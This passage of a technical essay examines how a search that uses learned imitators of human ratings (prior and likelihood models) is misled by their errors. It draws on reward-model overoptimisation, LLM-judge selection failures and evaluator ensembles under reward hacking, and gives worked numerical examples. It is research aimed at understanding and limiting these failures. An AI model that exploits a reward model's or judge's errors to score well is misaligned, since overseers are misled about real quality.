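If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would keep rising. They therefore attribute its eventual fall, and most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy's score to selection for noise. The attribution isn't certain, because heavy-tailed errors could also stop the gold score rising.

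### Newer judges and longer searches

The same problem appears in newer systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements instead of the gold score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods, still calls overoptimisation the best-known challenge in reward modelling.

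A judge can also look accurate but be of little use for selecting answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts had worse answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

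M_prior could mislead developers in the same way late in a search, when all the remaining candidates look sensible. GPT-5 also gave tied scores to about two thirds of the pairs of similar answers. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. Both figures are inflated because the pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, but the comparison still supports Barnes's preference for asking raters to choose between two options.

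*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes the closest recent parallel to a search for z. In its experiments, a language model looks for an instruction that helps it answer questions. At each step, the model writes four new versions of the current instruction, tests each on a small set of questions with known answers, and keeps the best if it beats the current one. The error comes from having few questions, so the results apply most directly to a search that saves work by scoring hypotheses on a sample of D.

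When the search used the same 16 questions for up to 20 steps, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The smaller sample also led to worse instructions when a small model sorted questions by type. Its real improvement was 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics problems, the larger sample made no clear difference to the improvement.

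The false gains were most striking when the search began with a good instruction. With 16 questions, the measured improvements averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on other questions changed by −2.2 and 0 points. Something similar could happen late in a search for z, when few changes still help and most apparent progress is error.

### From preferences to plausibility

The optimizer's curse applies to any noisy score, including plausibility ratings. Gao and colleagues' fitted constants depend on the models, the training data and how the search generates its candidates, so they don't carry over to plausibility ratings. None of these experiments used a model to search for statements that people would find plausible.

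Some differences make the preference results look too favourable. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as better, whereas human raters are inconsistent and disagree with each other. Gao and colleagues also left out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. For plausibility, that gap includes the biases all raters share. Finally, their curves average over many prompts, so good and bad selections partly cancel, but a search for z makes a single selection that every answer to D′ depends on.

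A search for z has the advantage that much of the score comes from known answers. To score well, an absurd page has to make M_L overrate the correct answers for thousands of data points, as well as get a high rating from M_prior. This protects well if M_L's errors are unrelated from one data point to the next, but poorly if a single phrase in z raises M_L's rating of every correct answer.

### Collecting fresh ratings as the search moves

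Barnes's procedure already addresses this by repeatedly retraining M_prior and M_L on fresh ratings of the hypotheses the search has reached. Christiano similarly argued that the likelihood model needs to be valid only near the current z. He thought learning such a model might not be much harder than learning to predict people's answers without any z.

Staying in a small neighbourhood helps because the model's errors on two nearly identical pages should be nearly identical too, so they cancel when the search compares the pages. Hu and Tang found a similar effect among rewrites of one instruction, where 40 to 56% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was common to all the rewrites and so couldn't affect which one won. However, the real differences between neighbours are also small. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, and the errors that neighbours don't share have a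 standard deviation of 0.5 nats, only 14% of the winner's lead over its neighbours is real.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining from their reinforcement-learning curve. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, with the same constants every time, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to ten adds 2.3βd, and going from ten to 100 adds the same amount again. The term with α doesn't change. Retraining keeps the search among texts that the model has learned to rate, but each new model has its own errors, and the search selects for those. The calculation is theoretical, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

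The loop also corrects only overestimates. When the models overrate a hypothesis, the search moves towards it, raters see it, and retraining lowers its score. The search avoids hypotheses the models underrate, so no one rates them. If the models start out 5 nats too low on the best kind of hypothesis, the loop may never correct the error. Developers can reserve some of the ratings for hypotheses the search has rejected, but this leaves fewer for the area around the current z.

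The human time required is substantial but not prohibitive. If each round needs 200 prior ratings at ten minutes each and 10,000 likelihood ratings at 30 seconds each, 50 rounds take about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. The search also has to pause after every round while the raters work.

### Several imitators and pessimistic scores

Developers can also train several imitators and average their ratings, so that a hypothesis can't win by exploiting one model's mistake. The benefit depends on how much the errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the fact that J models with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them are worth

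J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent models. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. Averaging four such imitators would reduce an error of 1 nat to 0.82 nats, and the models would then overrate the best of 1,000 equally good hypotheses by 2.6 nats instead of 3.2. Even an unlimited number of imitators with that correlation would only bring it down to 2.4.

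Some developers go further and use a pessimistic score, such as the lowest rating any model gives, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This guards against errors that only some of the models make. If all the models overrate the same text, they agree about it, so the penalty doesn't correct the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that analyzing the models' scores cannot reveal such an error without outside evidence or further assumptions. Models trained on the same human ratings are likely to share many errors because they lack the same kinds of examples.

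Pessimistic scoring had little effect in their experiment. Five judges rated 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the plain average gave a correct answer for 12 problems, by the lowest rating or the disagreement penalty for 13 each, and by the best single judge for 9. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but every method failed on most of the 44 problems. Across all the groups they tested, using five judges instead of one improved selection slightly and made the selected answers' scores less inflated.

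Each extra imitator also adds a full model's computation to every rating in the search. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that this makes ensembles impractical, since organisations typically train a single reward model for each domain, and it develops a pessimistic selection method that needs only one reward model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes several other recent selection rules, including Best-of-Tails, which estimates the shape of the scores' upper tail and uses it to set how pessimistic the selection is. Such a rule can respond to signs of heavy tails, but it uses only the model's scores, so it can't distinguish a long tail of errors from a long tail of good hypotheses.

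Smith and Winkler proposed shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation before choosing, and shrinking less reliable estimates more. If the assumptions are right, this removes the overestimate on average. It changes the winner only when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 nat around the average. A familiar hypothesis has an imitated lead of 4 nats with an error of 0.5, and a strange one has a lead of 5 nats with an error of 2. Shrinking reduces the familiar hypothesis's lead to 3.2 nats and the strange one's to 1, so the familiar one wins. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. To apply the method to M_prior, developers would need to know how large its errors are on strange hypotheses, which they can learn only by having people rate some.

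### Limits on how far the search may go

A simpler precaution is to restrict the search to hypotheses similar to those that people have rated. Developers could train a model to write hypotheses as people would, check the imitators' ratings on a random sample of its output, and search only among further samples from it. If the search returns the best of n samples, each hypothesis is at most n times as likely to be returned as to be drawn in a single sample. The expected squared error of the returned hypothesis is therefore at most n times the average squared error in the pool. If that average is 1, a search over ten samples returns a hypothesis with a root-mean-square error of at most 3.2 nats, however the errors are distributed. For 1,000 samples the limit is 32 nats, which is too weak to provide much assurance.

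Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model for the same purpose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues show that such a penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Raising the frequency of a one-in-a-million text to 1 in 100 adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but it raises the average reward enormously if the reward model overrates that text enormously. They didn't find such an easy gain in the reward models they tested. The highly rated text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

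Any limit on the search may exclude the best hypothesis. In the example with normal errors, stopping after 1,000 hypotheses instead of a million lowers the true score by 1.1 nats. Limits are worth this loss when large errors or unfamiliar texts are the main danger. Developers could have people rate the leading hypothesis at intervals and end the search once those ratings fall while the model's score still rises.

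### Rating the winner by hand

The last safeguard is to have people rate the hypothesis the search selects. These ratings are new, so selection hasn't inflated them. Hu and Tang tested the same idea in a search over instructions, scoring the original and final versions on 64 questions the search had never used. The average overestimate disappeared, and the typical error in the reported improvement fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

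People who learn that the models overrated the winner still don't know which hypothesis should have won. In the search over 1,000 hypotheses with true scores and errors of equal size, they would find that the winner's lead was 2.3 nats, not 4.6. The best hypothesis, with a lead of 3.2, would still be lower on the list, unidentified. If they rejected the winner and took the runner-up, they would face the same problem.

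Hu and Tang also tested a rule that chose a new instruction using half of the questions and accepted it only if it beat the current one on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule ended 1.6 points below accepting the instruction with the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. The check could block bad changes, but it left fewer questions for choosing a new instruction.

Having people rate a shortlist works much better. If they accurately rated the top 20 of the 1,000 hypotheses and kept the best, its true lead would average about 3.1 nats, nearly as large as z*'s. Rating the likelihood of 10,000 data points at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours per hypothesis, so the shortlist would take nearly 1,700 hours, or almost a year of one person's work. If D had billions of examples, people could rate only a sample.

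The shortlist works less well when large errors are common enough to fill it. In the search over a million hypotheses where the models overrated 1 in 10,000 by 15 nats, about 100 overrated hypotheses would rank above all the others and fill the top 20. Human ratings would still reveal these errors, and developers could retrain the imitators on those ratings and search again. The human ratings also need to be reliable, which is less certain when the search has favoured pages with persuasive arguments for their own claims.

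## How rating errors reach the final predictions

Some rating errors will remain even after a careful search with fresh ratings and a shortlist. Many don't affect the final answers, but others make M_test wrong about a whole class of new questions. To see why, we need to know what the procedure would produce if the models imitated people perfectly.

### What perfect imitation would give

Barnes wrote that the procedure would then match a correct Bayesian update on all of D, provided the prior term is the KL divergence between z and the person's prior beliefs. Her formula adds this divergence to the score, but it should be subtracted, because adding it rewards z for moving away from the prior. With that correction, her claim is true for only one reading of z.

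On that reading, z is a distribution q that gives each specific hypothesis h a weight q(h). Let p(h) be its prior weight, and P(D | h) the probability of all the known answers in D if h is true. The score is the average log likelihood minus the divergence:

score(q) = Σ q(h) log P(D | h) − Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)]

By Bayes' rule, p(h) × P(D | h) equals P(D) times the posterior probability of h. Substituting this into the score gives

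score(q) = log P(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q is the posterior. The highest-scoring z is therefore exactly what a Bayesian would believe after reading D.

This result requires the average of the log probabilities, but people who assume z would naturally give the average of the probabilities, and M_L would learn the log of that average. Suppose z gives equal weight to two claims about a kennel, that 90% of its dogs are huskies and that 10% are. A person who assumes z will say the next dog has a 50% chance of being a husky, but the result requires the average of the two logs, which is the log of 30%.

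The difference can change the result. Suppose the prior gives the two claims equal weight, and D contains 100 dogs from the kennel, 60 of them huskies. Each husky adds 2.2 nats of evidence for the 90% claim, and each other dog adds 2.2 nats for the 10% claim. The posterior therefore favours the 90% claim by 44 nats, making it practically certain. If the score instead uses the log of the averaged probability, the winning z gives the 90% claim a weight of only about 0.62, because this mixture predicts huskies about 60% of the time. Neither claim is right, so the mixture would predict the next dogs better, but it isn't the Bayesian answer. To get the exact update, developers would have to collect ratings under each specific hypothesis and average the logs.

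The equivalence also fails if z is a single hypothesis. The search then finds the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* mentions Barnes's claim that Christiano never intended this reading. Suppose three descriptions have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and people would label a photograph "husky" under the first and "malamute" under the other two. A Bayesian would favour "malamute" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the MAP estimate gives "husky". With plenty of data, one hypothesis often has nearly all the posterior probability, so the two methods agree, but they can still disagree when several hypotheses fit D equally well.

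### From rating errors to log odds

Now suppose the models make mistakes. Let a(z) be M_prior's error on hypothesis z, and let eᵢ(z) be M_L's error on data point i under z, both in nats. The imitated score M(z) is the true score S(z) plus all these errors. Subtracting the score of hypothesis B from that of hypothesis A gives

M(A) − M(B) = S(A) − S(B) + [a(A) − a(B)] + Σ [eᵢ(A) − eᵢ(B)]

The error in the log odds between A and B is the sum of the last two terms, which are the difference between their prior errors and the sum of the differences between their likelihood errors.

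Errors that are the same for both hypotheses cancel. If M_L underrates the right answer for a blurred photograph by 2 nats under both hypotheses, the error doesn't affect which hypothesis comes out as more probable, though the photograph itself may still favour one of them. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove more generally that two likelihood functions lead to the same posterior exactly when their logs differ by the same amount for every hypothesis.

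The remaining errors add up over D. Suppose the data truly favour A by 0.005 nats per data point. The table compares this advantage with a constant bias of 0.001 nats per point towards B, and with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per point:

| Data points | A's true advantage | Total bias towards B | Spread of the random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat |
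| 10,000 | 50 nats | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 nats | 1,000 nats | 100 nats |

With 10,000 data points, either kind of error typically changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000, but A stays ahead despite both because its advantage is 50 nats. Random errors do the most harm when D is small, because their total grows only with the square root of the number of data points, while the evidence grows in proportion to that number. The total bias grows as fast as the evidence, so if it exceeded A's true advantage, more data would only increase B's lead.

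If M_L gives an answer a probability of 0.9009 when people would say 0.9, the bias is about 0.001 nats. Over 10,000 data points, this adds up to about 10 nats, enough to outweigh the 9.2-nat advantage that the human prior gives the wolf-like description over the white-pixel rule, provided the two fit D equally well. With only the 100 photographs in the original example, M_L would have to make a much larger error, such as giving every photograph a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.9 under the wolf-like description.

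Independence is a generous assumption, since one model produces all the ratings and may misread the same phrase in z every time. If errors on different data points have an average correlation of r, the spread of their total is

0.1 × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)r])

For 10,000 data points, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the spread from 10 nats to about 100. A hypothesis with a true advantage of 50 nats then loses about 31% of the time. Developers are unlikely to notice such a weak correlation in ordinary accuracy figures, so they should measure how much M_L's total error varies across hypotheses.

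### What stability theorems guarantee

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) studies how much a posterior can change when its prior or likelihood is slightly wrong. It measures the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of hypotheses. This distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

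Suppose we scale the likelihoods so that the best-fitting hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, and the imitated likelihoods never exceed 1 either. Let Z be the average likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Then

distance between posteriors ≤ (average error in the total log likelihood) / Z

The average error is also weighted by the prior. For errors in the prior, the corresponding bound is 2/Z times the total variation distance between the two priors. So if the models' errors shrink to zero, the imitated posterior approaches the true one.

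The bound is too loose to be useful in a search. Suppose a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 1,000 fits D far better than all the others, so Z is about 0.001. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless the average error in the total log likelihood is below 0.001 nats, and errors of 10 nats were typical in the example with 10,000 data points.

The bound has to be this loose because an average weighted by the prior can be small even when the error on the most important hypothesis is large. If the winning hypothesis has a prior of 1 in a million, underrating it by 50 nats raises the average error by only 0.00005 nats but removes the entire 50-nat lead it should have had.

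Sprungk concludes that Bayesian inference becomes more sensitive to such errors as data accumulate. This is surprising but consistent with the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem. With enough data, the posterior settles on the truth whatever the prior, provided that the prior gives the region around the truth some probability. Suppose people give the wolf-like description a prior of 0.01, M_prior gives it zero but is otherwise accurate, and the data rule out every alternative. The two priors are only about 0.01 apart, but the posteriors are as far apart as they can be, because no amount of data can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

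The upper bounds show only that sensitivity can increase, but Cvetković and Lie add lower bounds and conclude that in general it will. However, the lower bounds for likelihood errors contain a factor that shrinks exponentially as the worst hypothesis fits worse. With a large D, some hypotheses fit thousands of nats worse than the best one, so these lower bounds are practically zero. The log-odds formula is a better guide here. A hypothesis that is 50 nats ahead of every other stays ahead under 10-nat errors, however concentrated the posterior is, and loses its lead only if some error exceeds that lead. Large errors are still a serious concern in a search, which tends to select hypotheses that the models overrate.

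A different kind of guarantee applies if developers sample hypotheses from the posterior instead of looking for the best one. Sampling would suit Christiano's view of z as a distribution. A common method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes a change to the current hypothesis at each step and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two hypotheses' posterior probabilities. Alquier, Friel and colleagues (2014), in *Noisy Monte Carlo*, analyse what happens when this ratio is only approximate. They assume that, from any starting point, the exact algorithm is within Cρⁿ of the posterior after n steps, where C and ρ are constants and ρ is below 1. If the average error in the ratio is at most δ, the approximate algorithm ends up within a fixed multiple of δ of the true posterior. When C is 1, the multiple is 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.99 and δ at 0.001, the final distance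 is then at most 0.1.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a longer run does no extra harm. A search that keeps the highest-scoring hypothesis has no such guarantee. However, δ has to cover the worst starting point. If the models overrate one page by 15 nats, the algorithm will reject nearly every change it should accept once it reaches that page, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Alquier and colleagues also note that their assumption about steady convergence is strong and usually hard to verify.

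### A wrong hypothesis that passes every check

A single error in the prior can be enough when the data don't favour either hypothesis, as with Barnes's two entries for "husky". Suppose people find the wolf-like description 20 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, instead of the 10,000 times assumed earlier. M_prior then has to be wrong by just over 3 nats for the rule to win. (An unknown β can't cause this by itself, because it changes the size of the gap but not its direction.)

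Keeping a distribution over hypotheses makes the failure less abrupt. The table gives the posterior weight of the wolf-like description for errors of different sizes in favour of the rule, if these are the only two candidates:

| Error in favour of the white-pixel rule | Weight of the wolf-like description | Single best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Wolf-like description |
| 1 nat | 88% | Wolf-like description |
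| 2 nats | 73% | Wolf-like description |
| 4 nats | 27% | White-pixel rule |
| 10 nats | 0.1% | White-pixel rule |

With an error of 4 nats, the distribution still gives the right description substantial weight, so the final predictions would reflect some uncertainty. With an error of 10 nats, the right description has too little weight for that.

Suppose the search returns only the white-pixel rule. Raters take the rule as given when they label a random sample of D′, so they label a husky on grass "not a husky" and a greyhound on snow "husky". M_test learns from these labels. Developers then compare its predictions with held-out labels from the same raters, who are still using the same rule. The two match because M_test has learned to predict how raters apply that rule.

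If D′ contains 10,000 photographs, of which 200 show huskies on grass and 300 show other dogs on snow, the rule gives the wrong answer for 500 of them, or 5%. But if M_test matches all 1,000 held-out labels, the developers can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the raters on no more than about 0.3% of D′. Both figures are correct because the check measures only how well M_test imitates the raters, who use the rule themselves.

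In this example, developers could catch the mistake by letting raters object to answers they had to give but don't believe. Anyone who has to call a greyhound a husky because it is standing on snow will probably object. This works only if the answers conflict with something raters already know. A wrong assumption in a long economic forecast might produce answers that look sensible to them.

### Two sources of error in the final answers

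We can separate the imitation error from the effect of choosing the wrong hypothesis. Let z* again be the hypothesis that scores highest on the true human ratings, and ẑ the one the search returns. For any set of questions with definite answers,

(share where M_test differs from people using z*) ≤ (share where M_test differs from people using ẑ) + (share where people using ẑ differ from people using z*)

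This holds because whenever M_test differs from people using z* on a question, either it differs from people using ẑ or the two groups of people differ from each other. In the husky example, the terms on the right are at most 0.3% and 5%. Held-out labels measure only the first term. z* can also be wrong, for instance because all the raters share a bias, so comparing M_test with the truth would add a third term.

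Developers can't measure the second term directly without knowing z*. They could estimate its size by giving each of several top-scoring hypotheses to a separate group of raters and having every group label the same sample of D′. If the labels agree on 99% of questions, the choice among these hypotheses has little effect. If they agree on only 80%, developers can start by investigating the questions where the labels differ. But high agreement doesn't show that the second term is small if M_prior rated z* so low that it wasn't tested.

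The second term is usually small for questions like those in D. Suppose ẑ scores higher than z* only because of a 10-nat error, and people find the two equally plausible. Then z* fits D better by at most 10 nats, or 0.001 nats per question if D has 10,000 questions. On further questions of the same kind, people using ẑ should do almost as well as people using z*.

That limit does not apply when D′ contains kinds of questions that are not in D. The white-pixel rule loses no accuracy on the photographs in D but fails on huskies in a meadow. Choosing the wrong hypothesis therefore harms predictions most on unfamiliar questions, which are the reason for using human judgement instead of an ordinary network.

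### Correcting an average with fresh ratings

Fresh human ratings can correct some of these errors without any retraining. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of model predictions with a small number of reliable human labels. To estimate an average, they take the model's average and subtract its average error on the cases that people have labelled:

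estimate = (average of N model ratings) − (average of model rating minus human rating on n checked cases)

If σ_gap is the standard deviation of the gaps between model and human ratings, and σ_model that of the model's ratings, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ_gap²/n + σ_model²/N)

Suppose M_test rates the plausibility of 10,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.40 and a standard deviation of 1. People also rate 200 of these answers, chosen at random, and their ratings average 0.25 lower than the model's. The differences between the two sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting the average difference gives a corrected average of 3.15, with a margin of error of 0.11.

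Treating the model's ratings as if people had given them would produce an estimate of 3.40 with a margin of 0.02. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against intervals like this, which are narrow but centred on the wrong value. Using only the 200 human ratings would give an unbiased estimate, but if those ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin would be 0.17. Reducing it to 0.11 without the model would take nearly 440 human ratings, so using the model more than halves the number needed.

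The correction can also make matters worse. If the gaps vary more than the human ratings do, the interval is wider than it would have been without the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem with a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. One way to adapt is to multiply the model's ratings by a weight λ. If model ratings are plentiful, the best choice of λ reduces the number of human checks needed to a share of

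1 − r²

where r is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. At a correlation of 0.5, developers still need 75% of the checks, and at 0.8 they need 36%. At zero, they save nothing. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which derives formulas for planning the number of human labels, likewise finds that uninformative predictions bring no saving. Researchers who plan as if model ratings were as good as human ones will collect too few labels.

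The basic method assumes that people label a random sample of the cases and that the model wasn't trained on those labels. A search that keeps retraining M_prior and M_L on the latest ratings can easily break the second assumption. A model's errors look too small on ratings it was trained on, so the correction is too small and the interval too narrow. Developers can set aside some fresh ratings for the correction only. If ratings are scarce, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes training several models on different parts of the labels and correcting each one with labels it hasn't seen. In its experiments, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than using half the labels for training and half for correction.

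For M_test, the corrected average estimates what people using ẑ would say. If ẑ is the white-pixel rule, the method will accurately estimate how many dogs in D′ people would call huskies under that rule.

### Why the choice of hypothesis is harder to correct

The same correction works less well for the search. Developers could have people rate a random sample of D under hypotheses A and B, measure M_L's average error in the difference between the two ratings, and subtract it. But the search uses the sum over D, so any uncertainty in that average is multiplied by the number of data points.

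Suppose M_L's error in the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per data point, and people check 200 of the 10,000 points. The estimated average error is uncertain by about 0.007 nats, and the sum by about 70. This is more than A's true advantage of 50 nats, so the corrected total could favor B. If M_L's errors were independent and averaged zero, its uncorrected total would be off by only about 10 nats, and the correction would make the choice less reliable. People would have to check about 5,000 points, half of D, to reduce the sampling uncertainty to 10 nats.

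Individual ratings are probably much noisier than this. If the gaps between human and model ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, 200 checks would leave the sum uncertain by about 350 nats. Checks on a random sample can still reveal a large error, such as a bias of 0.2 nats per point, which adds up to 2,000 nats, but they can't reveal a bias of 0.001 nats per point.

Instead of sampling at random, developers can have people rate only the photographs where the two pages lead to different ratings. Two pages that differ only in their entry for "husky" should lead people to the same ratings for most other breeds. If the ratings differ for only 300 of the 10,000 photographs, people can rate all 300 under both pages in five hours, at 30 seconds per rating. The difference on the other 9,700 is zero, so M_L's errors on them no longer affect the comparison. But developers first have to identify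 the 300 photographs. If they use M_L to do this, they may miss some that matter, like the greyhound on snow in the earlier example, which changed the relative score by 2.9 nats.

Errors in the prior take much less work to correct, because each hypothesis has only one prior. In the earlier example, averaging 25 people's ratings reduced their random differences to 0.4 nats, so 50 ratings would probably be enough to detect a 3-nat error in the comparison between the two husky entries. Knowing which hypotheses to compare is difficult, because the search avoids those that M_prior underrates.

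### A working predictor with a fitted prior

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a small predictor that works partly along these lines and is intended to model how people learn concepts from a few examples. A language model proposes hypotheses in English, and the predictor weights each one by a prior and a likelihood. It then predicts new cases by averaging over the weighted hypotheses.

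The first task was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge whether others belong too. After seeing 16, they might suspect the concept is square numbers, even numbers or powers of two. After also seeing 8, 2 and 64, they are nearly sure it is powers of two. Eight people had rated the test numbers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the model had to predict their average ratings.

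Ellis used an existing language model to turn each hypothesis into 384 numerical features, then fitted a weight for each feature so that the whole system's predictions matched people's judgements about the test numbers. Nobody had to rate how plausible each hypothesis was, which avoids many of the problems with such ratings. He also fitted a "temperature", a number that strengthens or weakens all the differences between hypotheses at once. It has a similar effect to β, and he could estimate it because people's final judgements depend on it.

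The likelihood needed no human ratings either. A language model translated each hypothesis into a short Python program, and running the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 showed which ones fitted. If a concept contains |C| numbers, the likelihood of an example x is

P(x | C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100

when x fits the concept, and only ε/100 when it doesn't. The small number ε allows for mistakes. Narrow concepts therefore gain from every example that fits. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only seven powers of two, so each of the four examples favours powers of two by up to 2 nats.

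The second task was harder. In an earlier study, 1,596 people had tried to learn 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest object", from batches of coloured shapes. The system used 100 new proposals per batch and explained 81% of the variance in people's held-out responses, far more than GPT-4 did on its own. Its accuracy was within 3% of people's. Fitting the prior to human judgements was critical because the untuned prior, a language model's probability for the text of a hypothesis, depended too much on its wording. *STRIVE* likewise found that a text's probability is a poor measure of its plausibility.

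Ellis found that the system reproduced some human mistakes. In one series of examples, the right answer was the largest object, but only if it was blue. Both people and the system seemed to learn "the largest blue object" instead. When he fitted the prior for accuracy alone, the system slightly outperformed people but matched their judgements less well. Developers of M_prior would also have to choose between accuracy and matching human judgements whenever training for accuracy would produce a better prior than the human one.

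He also tested the prior on two concepts that had not been used to fit it, with 16 new participants. The system correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority colour" after two batches. It predicted four batches for "shapes with the least common colour", and people needed three. These results are encouraging, but two concepts are a very small test.

These results show that a prior learned from human judgements can support accurate predictions, but they are weaker evidence about imitative generalisation as a whole. The system had no M_L, so rating errors could not accumulate over a large D. Even with an M_L, errors would have had little room to accumulate, because each concept had at most a few dozen examples. The system also considered only a modest number of hypotheses and averaged over them, which limits the harm from overrating any one of them. The test cases were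 of the same kind as the examples, with no change like the one from snow to grass.

A fuller test could measure each source of error separately. Researchers would choose a subject on which they know the answers for D′ but the raters don't. With 50 hypotheses and 200 data points, people could provide all 10,000 likelihood ratings in about 83 hours and all 50 prior ratings in about eight, so the researchers could find z*. They would then find ẑ by running the same search with M_prior and M_L, trained on ratings of other hypotheses. Separate groups would use z* and ẑ to label a sample of D′. Comparing those labels with each other, with M_test and with the true answers would show how much accuracy each step loses. Even if the test found little error, it would be a poor guide to a search over billions of examples, because a bias of 0.001 nats per point adds up to only 0.2 nats over 200 data points.
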